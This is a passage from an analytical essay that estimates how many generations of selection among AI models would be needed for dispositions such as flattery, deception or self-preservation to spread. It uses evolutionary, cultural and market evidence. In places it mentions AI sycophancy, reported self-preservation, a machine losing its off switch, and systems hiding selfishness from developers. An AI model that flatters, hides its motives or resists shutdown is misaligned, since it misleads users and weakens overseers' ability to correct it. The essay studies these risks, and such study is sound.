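Yudkowsky, an AI researcher best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, made an early version of the argument that generations would be too few. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007), he responds to the claim that limited resources and competitors who pass on their characteristics are enough to create selection pressure by asking how much pressure they create. Companies compete, fail and occasionally spin off new companies. But much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who cannot be copied, so its descendants may hardly resemble it after four generations. In that case, the effects of any selection more than four generations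 ago have been lost.

A simple model shows how severe this limit is. Suppose each round of selection shifts the average of some trait by an amount S, and successors keep only a fraction r of everything gained so far. After many rounds the total gain levels off at

S × r / (1 − r)

If successors keep half of the gain from each round, the total never exceeds S, the effect of one round. It reaches 94% of that limit after four rounds, so another thousand generations would add almost nothing. If they keep 99%, the total can reach 99 times S. DNA is copied far more accurately, with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage can therefore spread through a population over 768 generations and still be there for a second gene to build on. He estimates at most ten generations for corporations, even if they copied themselves perfectly.

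Frequent replacement is another of his conditions. He illustrates it with imaginary nanodevices, microscopic machines that build copies of themselves. They would soon run out of material, because two hundred doublings would turn one device into more devices than the Earth has atoms. After that, selection could continue only if new devices kept replacing many of the old ones. The devices could also copy their instructions perfectly, and designers could prevent inheritable variation by encrypting the instructions so that a single error would make them unreadable.

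AI systems fall somewhere between Yudkowsky's two examples. A new frontier model inherits from the previous one only indirectly, so r may be low for many of its dispositions. Derivatives and agent instructions inherit much more accurately, so Yudkowsky's objection about copying is weak for them, and the argument depends on how many rounds of replacement they go through.

Yudkowsky also argues that selection contributes less information than design does. If half the companies in a market fail, that can settle at most one yes-or-no question about which features are better. Ten such rounds can pick out one design from 1,024. A complex feature may take hundreds of yes-or-no choices to specify, and an engineer can supply them all at once. This explains why companies have elaborate features after so few generations. People designed those features, and bankruptcy only removed some of them.

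Selection needs these conditions to build complex adaptations, but a simple change can matter without all of them. If one self-copying machine lost its off switch, selection could favour that single change, and the machine's descendants could soon outnumber the machines that still stop when told to.

### What machine learning selects

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that evolution and machine learning select different things. An animal that dies young leaves no descendants, so every ability animals have exists because it, or something linked to it, helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In machine learning, Drexler writes in *The Resource Frame* (2026), "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures". Developers keep parameters that do well on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, and procedures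 that reliably produce useful systems. None of these criteria rewards a system for continuing to exist. Many AI products also combine dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop, so there may be no single system that a self-preservation instinct could protect.

This is a good reason not to expect ordinary training to instil a survival instinct as evolution did in animals. It doesn't rule out selection among whole systems, because Drexler also says that systems get deployed according to how well they serve people. This kind of selection can favour an assistant that has no desire to survive, as long as its traits make customers keep it and developers imitate it. Drexler expects such pressure and considers it dangerous. He warns of AI that evolves to please people at the cost of their judgement and independence, much as social media companies caused harm by optimising for attention.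 He and Hendrycks have similar worries about flattery, but they differ over whether selection will also favour systems that seek power for themselves.

### Testing the claim of thousands of generations

Boudry doesn't say how he arrived at thousands of generations, and in *What Does AI Want?* he writes of "millions of rounds of selection and reproduction". At one generation a month, a thousand generations take 83 years and a million take 83,000. Thousands is a reasonable figure for a drive that selection has to build from nothing, since ten successive changes would take about 7,700 generations if each took the 768 that Yudkowsky gives. Companies that replace their products every few months would fall far short of that.

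But AI systems that learn from human writing start with tendencies they picked up from it. Boudry himself argues that language models appear to deceive because they learn from texts in which people lie in similar situations. Drexler calls this the mimicry channel. *Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, similarly finds that imitation of human behaviour explains reported cases of AI self-preservation better than a newly emerged drive does. All three use imitation to argue that AI has not developed drives of its own, but imitation also gives selection existing variation to work on. A tendency that 1% of systems already have could take over in 96 generations with a 10% advantage. It is also less likely to be lost by chance. By Yudkowsky's figures, a single new mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of ever taking over, because chance usually eliminates it while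 it is rare. Many models learn from much the same human writing, so a tendency found there can start out in many systems at once.

Boudry replies that an imitated goal is not a real one. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the markings affect how many copies of its genes survive. He argues that a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives. Whether a disposition affects future spread is the right test, and it doesn't require an inner drive, since the moth has none. But AI systems may pass it for some dispositions and not others. Boudry writes that companies, regulators and consumers push AI to be obedient and helpful, "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". By his own account, then, human choice already favours flattery. Open deception may be different, because if developers retrain every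 system they catch lying, as Boudry says they do, lying could be a disadvantage, and more generations would make it rarer.

Imitated habits may also spread slowly because they appear only in some situations. Suppose a habit gives a system a 10% advantage in only one task out of twenty. Its average advantage is then 0.5%, and it needs about 1,840 generations to go from 1% of systems to 99%. That is close to Boudry's lower figure, though for a different reason, since the habit already exists but seldom helps. Flattery can affect almost every conversation, so it needs far fewer generations.

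Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a system that understood how people were selecting it could hide its selfishness to avoid being weeded out. They reply that this is nearly circular, because the system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. However, it could pick up that first trace of selfishness by imitating human writing. Their stronger argument is that natural selection could build on the trace only if systems became slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no convincing reason to expect that. They leave aside cases in which a system becomes dangerously deceptive without this gradual build-up, because natural selection would not be the cause, but a small number of generations offers no protection in those cases.

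## How many generations biological and cultural selection have needed

In the many populations biologists have watched, a substantial change has taken anywhere from one generation to more than 30,000. The range is wide mainly because selection was much stronger in some cases than in others, and some populations already had the trait while others had to evolve it. Neither Boudry's figure of thousands of generations nor the 96 that the odds formula gives for a 10% advantage comes from such observations.

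### A disposition bred in foxes

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. Tameness is a disposition, so his experiment resembles people choosing AI systems by how they behave more closely than experiments on size or colour do. Trut (1999) describes the method in *Early Canid Domestication*. Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, until a pup was six or seven months old, an experimenter offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. Only the tamest foxes bred, which in later years meant 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. The team did not train the foxes and allowed them little contact with people, so that any lasting change would have to come from breeding.

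By the sixth generation, a few foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. The team called these foxes the elite. They were then 2% of the population, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that they were 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70% to 80% of the population after 30 to 35 generations.

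Going from 2% to 75% in about 27 generations equals an advantage of roughly 20% per generation. That is modest, given that the team kept 19 out of 20 males from breeding. One reason is that only about 35% of the variation in how the foxes reacted to people was genetic, so pups inherited only part of their parents' extra tameness. To prevent inbreeding, the team also brought in foxes from commercial farms, which probably slowed the gain in tameness.

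Belyaev started with farmed foxes, though popular accounts often say they were wild. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the founders' ancestors to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where breeders had farmed foxes since the 1880s and the animals were unusually friendly. Belyaev then favoured exceptionally calm ones. Lord and colleagues conclude that the experiment acted on genetic variation the foxes already had. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the Siberian foxes, draws the same conclusion from how fast they changed in the first ten generations. Counting from the experiment's start in 1959 also leaves out about seventy years of farming, during which foxes that could not cope with captivity left few young.

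Animals without this head start did much worse. Trut reports that of 50 river otters caught in the wild, only eight contributed to the next generation, and Lord and colleagues say that the team gave up on them. By contrast, rats that already lived near people changed significantly within 13 generations. In another experiment, dogs bred from nervous founders changed within three. According to *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, a population with no variation can still respond to selection, but only after a delay while new mutations build up.

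Ten generations can therefore be enough to make a disposition much more common if some of the population already has it and breeders select as strictly as Belyaev did. Some AI systems already flatter, so the first condition holds for flattery. The second is more doubtful, because few markets eliminate 19 products out of 20 for a single trait.

The foxes are also the main evidence for a more worrying idea, that selecting for one disposition changes traits nobody selected for. Trut reports white patches, floppy ears and curled tails from about the eighth generation, and Belyaev thought breeding for tameness had altered hormones that affect the whole body. But Lord and colleagues found that several of these traits already existed on the Canadian farms. White patches were more common in the selected foxes than in unselected ones (12% against 1%), but floppy ears were almost equally rare in both.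 The populations were also small enough for drift to produce large genetic differences. Drift could reasonably explain a coat colour, but it explains tameness much less well, because tameness kept increasing as the team selected for it.

### Fast changes that reversed

Natural selection has occasionally worked even faster than Belyaev did. In 1977 a drought hit Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos where researchers had measured 751 medium ground finches the year before. Most of the remaining seeds were large and hard. About 85% of the finches died, according to LitCharts' *A Special Providence*, a study guide to a book about the research, and the largest birds with the largest beaks survived best. *Fluctuating selection*, a review of such cases, gives a rate of change for 1976 to 1978 that works out to an increase of about 5% in beak depth, or about half a millimetre on the average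 depth of 9.6 mm given in Memorial University's *Adaptation in Darwin's Finches*. A generation of these finches lasts about four and a half years, so the change took no more than one generation.

Heavy rain in 1983 then favoured plants with small, soft seeds, which made smaller beaks an advantage. At the rate given in *Fluctuating selection*, the population lost the extra 5% in about six years.

Grant and Grant, in *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, followed the medium ground finch and the cactus finch from the early 1970s to 2001, or about six generations. Beak and body measurements were highly heritable, with h² between 0.5 and 0.9, and the breeders' rule predicted the next generation's beaks well. But nobody could have predicted the birds' size and beak shape in 2001 from the 1973 measurements, because the weather kept changing which birds did best. The cactus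 finch's beak also became blunter in the 1990s, mainly because cactus finches interbred with medium ground finches and only in small part because of selection.

Even two droughts can favour opposite traits. Science in the Classroom's *The search for beak genes in Darwin's finches* describes a later drought in which medium ground finches were competing with a larger species. This time, selection acted against birds with the large-beak version of one stretch of DNA, with a coefficient of 0.59. If this means they were 59% less likely to survive, the favoured birds survived at about 2.4 times their rate. An advantage that large can transform a population within a few generations, but it can also disappear once the competitors or the food supply change.

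Selection in the wild is usually much weaker. The University of Utah's lecture notes *Quantitative characters III* (2024) summarise a review of 54 measured rates of change in animals, which found a median of 3% of a standard deviation per generation. (The standard deviation measures a population's spread, and about two-thirds of individuals usually lie within one standard deviation of the average.) A later review of more than 2,000 traits found a median of 0.5%. By comparison, the foxes' average tameness moved by about 10% of a standard deviation per generation, assuming tameness followed a bell curve and the standard for elite foxes stayed the same.

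At 3% of a standard deviation per generation, a population would move three standard deviations in a hundred generations, far enough for almost every individual to lie beyond the old average. Fossils show much slower change. According to the same notes, recent rates are a thousand to ten thousand times faster than long-term rates because the direction of change reverses so often. Many generations therefore produce a large total change only if selection keeps favoring the same direction. A disposition in AI could also go back and forth if customers want agreeable assistants one year and blunt ones the next.

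### Traits that selection had to build

The longest-running experiment on evolution in bacteria shows that a new ability can take much longer to evolve. In 1987 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, each in its own flask, which holds hundreds of millions of bacteria by the end of a day. *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a review, reports that researchers still transfer the bacteria to fresh flasks daily after more than 68,000 generations. The review suggests that twenty years before it was written, a biologist might have expected the bacteria to stop improving after a few thousand generations, but they were still adapting after 61,500.

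The flasks contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012), in *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, report that one population gained the ability to feed on it after 31,000 generations. This took about 15 years, during which the 12 flasks went through about 370,000 generations in total. No other flask produced the ability in the next twenty years, according to Minnich and Hovde (2025) in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*.

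The first mutation was not especially rare. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* explains that it could apparently occur at any time. It switched on a protein that carries citrate into the cell, which gave the bacteria a weak ability to use citrate. But they needed a second mutation to use citrate fully. Descendants of the first mutant had to survive long enough to acquire it while competing with bacteria that had other useful mutations. Whether the weak ability helped at all depended on which other mutations the bacterium already had.

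Stronger selection can greatly shorten this wait. Minnich and Hovde's laboratory kept *E. coli* in conditions where citrate was the main food left, and obtained 46 separate citrate-using strains in 12 to 100 generations. Lenski's bacteria had glucose every day, so a slight ability to use citrate gave them little advantage. The 31,000 generations they took therefore depended on the strength of selection as well as the trait itself. An AI ability that brings only a small benefit in ordinary use might likewise take a very long time to evolve, but appear quickly when success depends on it.

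In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues directly tested the importance of intermediate steps, using self-copying computer programs in a system called Avida. Each population held up to 3,600 programs. The programs started as identical copies that could only reproduce, and random copying errors changed their instructions. Programs that performed a logical operation received extra energy, which let them run and reproduce faster. The simplest operations doubled a program's energy, while the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and identifies where they match.

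After about 15,900 generations, measured by the ancestor's speed of reproduction, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned extra energy, and none evolved it, even though they produced nearly twice as many different programs. The 32-fold reward for EQU had no effect because no program came close enough to earn it. Yet no particular intermediate step was essential. When the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, 34% of populations still evolved EQU.

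In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in full, EQU appeared after about 4,400 generations and 111 rounds of mutation. Of these rounds, 45 helped the program, 48 made no difference and 18 did harm. The last round before EQU more than halved the program's fitness by destroying a simpler operation. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU stopped working.

Boudry's figure of thousands of generations fits these cases quite well, provided selection has to build the trait without a planner. Avida also shows what could shorten or lengthen that wait in AI. Developers already reward planning, persuasion and long-term memory for commercial reasons, so a system that seeks control might acquire several of the abilities it needs even if seeking control brings no advantage along the way. But if the last step is a hidden motive that brings no advantage until the system can act on it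 safely, selection won't favour the motive until then.

### Haldane's limit on replacing many genes

In a 1957 paper, reprinted in *Selected genetic papers* (Haldane, 1990), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked how quickly selection can replace many genes in a population. For a new gene to take over, carriers of the old one must die earlier or have fewer offspring. Haldane showed that the total number of these deaths hardly depends on how strong selection is. Weak selection causes fewer in each generation but takes correspondingly longer.

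Suppose a useful gene starts in one out of every 10,000 individuals, in a species with one copy of each gene. The total number of deaths from selection needed for the gene to spread is then about 9.2 times the population size (9.2 is the natural logarithm of 10,000). Species with two copies of each gene usually need more deaths, and Haldane took 30 times the population size as a typical figure.

He then considered how many such deaths a species could afford. Haldane thought that selection could probably reduce survival by only about 10%, compared with the best genetic type, over long periods. If replacing a gene costs 30 times the population and selection can pay one-tenth of a population per generation, it can complete one replacement every 300 generations on average:

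30 / 0.1 = 300

Haldane's figure of 300 generations is the average interval between completed gene replacements, and several replacements can be in progress at once. In finches, 300 generations would be about 1,350 years. If selection is strong enough to halve survival, the interval falls to about 43 generations. At the 300-generation rate, which Haldane preferred and which fitted the slow changes in the fossil record, two closely related species that differ in a thousand genes would need at least 300,000 generations to diverge. Haldane still expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision".

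Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, explain that Haldane compared the population with an ideal individual carrying every useful gene that was spreading at the time. When many genes are spreading at once, such an individual probably doesn't exist. The mathematician Warren Ewens instead compared the population with the best individual likely to be alive, which reduced the estimated interval to about 20 generations for genes with a 1% advantage.

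A different calculation, by Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein, avoids the ideal individual altogether. It asks how many surplus offspring selection has to work with:

generations between replacements = ln(1/p₀) / ln(k)

Here p₀ is the gene's starting share of the population, and k is the number of offspring per parent left for selection to act on after deaths unrelated to genes. If p₀ is one in 10,000 and k is 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's 10%, the interval is 97 generations. If k is 2, it is about 13.

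The 10% was largely a guess. Matheson and colleagues checked it with data on 517 genetic types of thale cress, a small flowering plant, grown in eight combinations of place, watering and crowding. Between 8.5% and 95% of the deaths contributed to selection, depending on the conditions. The proportions in nature could be quite different from those in these experimental plots, but the results show that 10% is not a general ceiling. *Resampling the pool of genotypic possibilities* reports a further challenge from its authors' earlier work, which found that useful genes in sexually reproducing populations spread equally fast no matter how many were under selection.

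Haldane's limit matters even less for software, because software is so easy to copy. If a developer could make a thousand copies of each promising agent and keep the best, k would be 1,000 and the interval would fall below two generations. Three hundred generations is therefore a poor minimum for AI, though it was a reasonable estimate for slowly breeding animals. Judging which of the thousand copies was best on many traits at once would be harder than making them.

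### Change in tools, customs and firms

Culture is often a better comparison for AI than genetics, because people can deliberately change what they pass on and can copy from strangers as well as parents. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates of change in human technologies, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. The typical measurement changed by 2.2% in technologies and 1.4% in animals over one year, and by 42% and 6% over a thousand years.

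These figures also show how badly short-term rates predict long-term change. If arrowheads kept growing by 2.2% a year for a thousand years, they would end up nearly three billion times as long. But many changes cancel out, and a tool stops changing once it works well enough. People made Japanese swords in much the same way for nearly 700 years. For the same reason, measuring how much more flattering AI systems became between two releases, then multiplying by the number of releases expected in the next decade, would probably overestimate the change.

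Perreault's comparison gives little evidence of how much of the cultural change came from selection, because the technologies also changed through deliberate improvement and drift. Technologies also have no natural generation. Perreault used 20 years, about the length of a human generation, but a potter can copy a new design within a week. The results support the view that culture can change faster than bodies, but they don't support any particular count of cultural generations.

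Selection can be very slow when it acts on whole societies. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used ethnographers' records from New Guinea to estimate how often local groups disappeared, usually because neighbours defeated them and the survivors scattered. About 2% to 31% of groups disappeared in each 25-year generation. They estimated that, at these rates, a custom that helped a group survive would take 500 to 1,000 years, or 20 to 40 generations, to spread from one group to most of its neighbours.

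The number of generations is close to the number in the fox experiment, but each one took 25 times as long. A custom can spread much faster if people imitate successful neighbours, because no group has to lose a war first. AI companies can also copy a rival's product long before the rival drives them out of business, so the rate at which companies fail does not limit how fast a disposition spreads among their products.

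Economists have measured something similar for businesses by dividing productivity growth into parts that resemble the two terms of the Price equation. One part comes from selection, as productive businesses expand and unproductive ones shrink or close, and the other comes from businesses improving their own methods. In *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan studied American factories between 1977 and 1987. About half of the growth came from factories improving, about a quarter from new factories replacing those that closed, and the remaining quarter from production moving between surviving factories, mostly towards those that were improving. A different way of dividing the same growth attributes about 65% to the factories' own improvement.

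In American shops during the 1990s, by contrast, the same economists found that nearly all the growth in output per worker came from new shops replacing less productive ones. Many of the new shops belonged to national chains, which repeat one format in many places, so retention was high.

Intelligent managers ran the businesses in both industries, yet selection contributed about a third to a half of the productivity growth in one and almost all of it in the other, so the presence of designers doesn't determine how much selection matters. Selection seems to matter most where copying a successful design is easier than changing an existing business. But owners want productivity, so these studies cannot show whether selection would spread a trait that owners were trying to remove.

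The table orders the cases by the number of generations they took. For the New Guinea groups and the technologies, it counts human generations.

| Case | Strength of selection | Trait present at the start? | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finches' beaks deepen by 5% | About 85% of birds died | Yes | 1 or less | 2 |
| Elite foxes reach 18% of pups | In later years, 4–5% of males and 20% of females bred | Yes, in a milder form | 10 | About 10 |
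| A helpful custom spreads among New Guinea groups | 2–31% of groups disappeared per generation | Yes, in one group | 20–40 | 500–1,000 |
| Elite foxes reach 70–80% of the population | As above | Yes, in a milder form | 30–35 | About 40 |
| A typical measurement of a technology changes by 42% | Unknown, and mixed with design | Yes | 50 | 1,000 |
| One gene replaces another (Haldane's average interval) | Survival reduced by 10% | Yes, but rare | 300; later estimates 20–97 | About 1,350 for finches |
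| EQU evolves in the traced Avida population | Energy multiplied by 32, with rewards for simpler steps | No | About 4,400 | Not applicable |
| *E. coli* evolves the ability to feed on citrate | Weak, because glucose was available | No | About 31,000 | About 15 |

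## How many AI models compete and how often they are replaced

Frontier AI models are a much smaller population than the 130 foxes Belyaev started with. About eight lineages compete at the end of 2026, and each has probably had only a few generations trained from scratch since 2023.

### Counting the frontier lineages

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sells a fifth lineage, Grok. China adds at least two more, GLM and Kimi. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work behind Anthropic's rapid growth. That makes seven lineages, or about fifteen with all ten of China's large developers, and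 eight is a reasonable rough estimate.

Customers concentrate on fewer than eight. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated how American companies divided their spending on language models in 2025. Anthropic received 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, which left 12% for everyone else. A market with those shares is about as concentrated as one split equally among three or four rivals. (The study comes from Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic.)

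Each company also sells several models at once. The data company Databricks, which tracks AI use at thousands of enterprises, listed six current Anthropic models and six from OpenAI in early November 2026. These may not be twelve independent variants, because a disposition that comes from a company's shared data or training methods will probably appear in all six of its models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are even the same underlying model with different safeguards.

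### How often new versions appear

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining, the longer and more expensive stage, teaches the model to predict a huge quantity of text. Further training then shapes how it behaves. Retuning a model repeats only the second stage, so a company can release retuned models much more often than newly pretrained ones.

Companies seldom disclose whether a new release is a newly trained model or an update of an earlier one. OpenAI has been relatively open about a few releases. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, said that it had trained GPT-4o (May 2024) as a new model, and presented GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a step forward in scaling up pretraining. These releases came 14 and 9 months apart, or about a year on average. For other models, the best available guide is the whole number in the name, but it is a rough guide because GPT-4.5 kept the number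 4.

| Lineage | First releases under each whole number | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 (March 2023), 2 (July 2023), 3 (March 2024), 4 (May 2025), 5 (mid-2026) | About 10 months |
| GPT | 4 (March 2023), 5 (August 2025), 6 (September 2026) | About 21 months |

The dates for Claude 3 and 4 match those that Anthropic puts in its model names, which appear in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

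Releases of all kinds come much faster. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. China's ten large developers released at least 28 more between January and late September 2026, so the twelve companies together released one about every six days. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted one a day by early 2027.

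These pooled figures exaggerate the speed of evolution. The pooled interval falls whenever another company starts releasing models, even if no company has become faster. It also falls when a company releases the same generation in several sizes. For example, endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions, lists Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within 15 days of one another, but all three belong to the same generation. Following a single product gives a better measure. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, so successive versions were 57 and 60 days apart.

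Customers adopt new versions quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to many AI models. Models there have a half-life of six weeks, and most traffic goes to models less than two months old. A model that loses half its traffic every six weeks keeps about 5% after six months. Formal retirement takes longer. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a year and Claude 3 Haiku after about two. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retires old models because keeping them available is costly and complex.

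Much of this turnover involves no selection. When Anthropic announced the retirement of Opus 4.5, it recommended Opus 5.5 as the replacement. A customer who follows that advice stays with Claude, so any difference in how much the two versions flatter users arises in transmission from one version to the next.

### What limits the interval

A pretraining run occupies many chips for weeks or months, and a company with a fixed supply of chips cannot start another large run without interrupting the first. Researchers must then retune and test the resulting model. Customers also need time to evaluate new models. IT之家 describes managers and technicians who spend considerable effort comparing the models' prices and abilities, and one startup's chief executive complained of "model fatigue".

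Governments may also delay releases. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noticed a lull among the leading companies in August 2026 and mentioned a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. The lull ended within two weeks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the burst of releases that followed partly to people returning from their summer holidays. Companies can also slow down by choice, as Anthropic did when it postponed pretraining its next model until January 2027.

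AI could shorten the interval between models by doing more of the research. According to 新智元, Anthropic reported that Claude could lead less than 1% of the company's AI research and development on its own in February 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August. At OpenAI, AI agents put in 3.1 times as many working days as human researchers by mid-August. The OpenAI figure measures effort, and an agent may achieve much more or much less in a day than a researcher does.

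Suppose a six-month generation consists of three months of research and three months of training runs and testing. If AI did 26% of the research instantly, the generation would still take 5.2 months. If it did 90% instantly, the generation would take 3.3 months. Better algorithms could also shorten the training runs, because a run that needs half as much computation finishes in half the time on the same chips. But a company might prefer to use the saved computation to train a larger model. Automation seems likely to shorten the interval between retuned models first, because retuning skips pretraining.

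### The growth a disposition would need by 2030

Suppose 10% of AI use in December 2026 goes to models with some disposition. For that share to reach 90% by December 2030, the ratio of their use to their rivals' use must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. The fewer generations there are in those four years, the faster these models must multiply relative to their rivals in each generation.

| Length of a generation | Generations in four years | Advantage needed per generation | Advantage needed per year |
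|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 | 200% | 200% |
| 6 months | 8 | 73% | 200% |
| 3 months | 16 | 32% | 200% |

As the last column shows, the odds have to triple every year whichever interval applies, so an advantage of 32% at the shorter interval amounts to the same yearly change as one of 200% at the longer interval. At the foxes' rate of about 20% per generation, going from 10% to 90% would take 24 generations, or six years at three months each.

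Market shares can show whether tripling is realistic, because their growth can be calculated per year without defining an AI generation. Tully and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's share of enterprise spending rose from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, which multiplied its odds by about 2.2 a year. Google's share rose from 7% to 21% over the same two years, multiplying its odds by about 1.9 a year, while OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27%. These are large shifts for such a big market, but even at Anthropic's rate, going from 10% to 90% would take five and a half years.

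More recent data come from Ramp, an expense-management company that tracks payments by more than 70,000 American businesses. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that 34.4% of these businesses paid Anthropic in April 2026, up 3.8 points in a month, while 32.3% paid OpenAI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist, Kharazian (2026), gives October figures of 44.8% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI. Part of that rise may come from a change in how Ramp tracks vendors, which Ramp explains in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*

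Adoption also differs from market share, because a business can pay for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, found that 16% of businesses did so early in 2026, twice the proportion of a year before. The ratio of the two companies' adoption rates is therefore more informative. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, gives rates of 41% for Anthropic and 39% for OpenAI in May. Between May and October, the ratio of Anthropic's rate to OpenAI's rose by about 5%, or roughly 12% a year.

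Adoption can grow much faster in short bursts. In October, SpaceXAI's adoption rose from 4.1% to 6.3% of Ramp's businesses, which increased the odds that a business used it by 57%. If the odds kept growing at that rate, adoption would reach 90% within eleven months. But such a burst can fade quickly, as Anthropic's did when its adoption barely moved between July and October.

The estimates differ on market shares as well as on how fast they change. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a survey by the venture-capital firm a16z, put OpenAI's share of enterprise spending at about 56%, twice Menlo's estimate. But both surveys found that Anthropic and Google were gaining on OpenAI, and neither showed any lineage close to taking over.

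### How much of a market shift a disposition could explain

Businesses change AI suppliers mainly for reasons unrelated to the models' dispositions. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that businesses regularly switch when new models are released, and that cost and data-storage rules hurt Anthropic's most expensive model. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* also cites outages as a reason. Price matters a great deal too. Kitson reports that in August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the text that passed through Vercel's gateway, and the average price of processing text there fell by 23.2%.

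Suppose a disposition accounted for one-tenth of Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025, measured on a logarithmic scale so that growth rates add up. The disposition would then have an advantage of about 8% a year, and its share would take 55 years to rise from 10% to 90%. One-tenth is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real fraction. The fraction could be much higher for flattery in consumer chatbots, because people who chat for company may care more about manner than about price or coding ability. The business data provide little information about those users.

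A disposition can also spread faster than any company that has it grows, because rivals can copy it. If developers make three lineages more agreeable after seeing that users like it, and each lineage has 10% of the market, the disposition's share rises by 30 percentage points even if no customers switch. In a market with so few competitors, copying could matter more than customers switching. But copying requires a developer to notice the disposition and decide to adopt it, unless it happens as a side effect of, for example, training on a rival's output.

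### Luck in a small population

Selection is weak in small populations because chance outweighs small advantages. Biologists use the rule of thumb that a variant's advantage reliably decides the outcome only when N × s is well above 1, where N is the number of competing individuals and s is the size of the advantage. For eight lineages and a 10% advantage, N × s is 0.8.

A model that the statistician Patrick Moran published in 1958 shows what this means. In each step, one individual makes a copy of itself, and the copy replaces an individual picked at random. Fitter individuals are more likely to make the copy. If one individual starts with a relative fitness of r, where r = 1 + s, the chance that its descendants eventually replace everyone else is

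(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

| Advantage of the variant | Chance of takeover among 8 | Chance of takeover among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 17.0% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 50.2% | 50.0% |

Among a thousand competitors, a variant with a 10% advantage is 91 times as likely to take over as it would be by luck alone. Among eight, the same advantage raises its chance only from 12.5% to 17%. This supports Boudry and Friederich's doubts about selection at the frontier, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because a variant with a 10% disadvantage still has an 8% chance of taking over among eight lineages and practically none among a thousand. A harmful disposition could become standard because the company whose models had it was lucky in other ways.

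Companies don't replace one another at random, but luck may still matter because customers' choices may not be very independent. Thousands of independent choices would average out much of the luck. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses on Ramp, and that these are mostly venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services whose spending moves together. A new coding tool that appeals to one of them probably appeals to many.

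Money and chips can also decide which lineage grows. Kharazian attributes SpaceXAI's rise to a strong coding product and a popular consumer agent, and mentions its "immense compute advantage". Grok's dispositions will spread as it grows, even if customers are indifferent to them. Such accidents mostly cancel out in a large population, because lucky individuals have all sorts of traits. But among only eight lineages, a trait that has no effect on success will still have a correlation with success above 0.38 or below -0.38 about a third of the time. So the covariance term of the Price equation could be large in any given year for a disposition that nobody is selecting, and could reverse the next year when another company has more chips.

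### How much a market can specify

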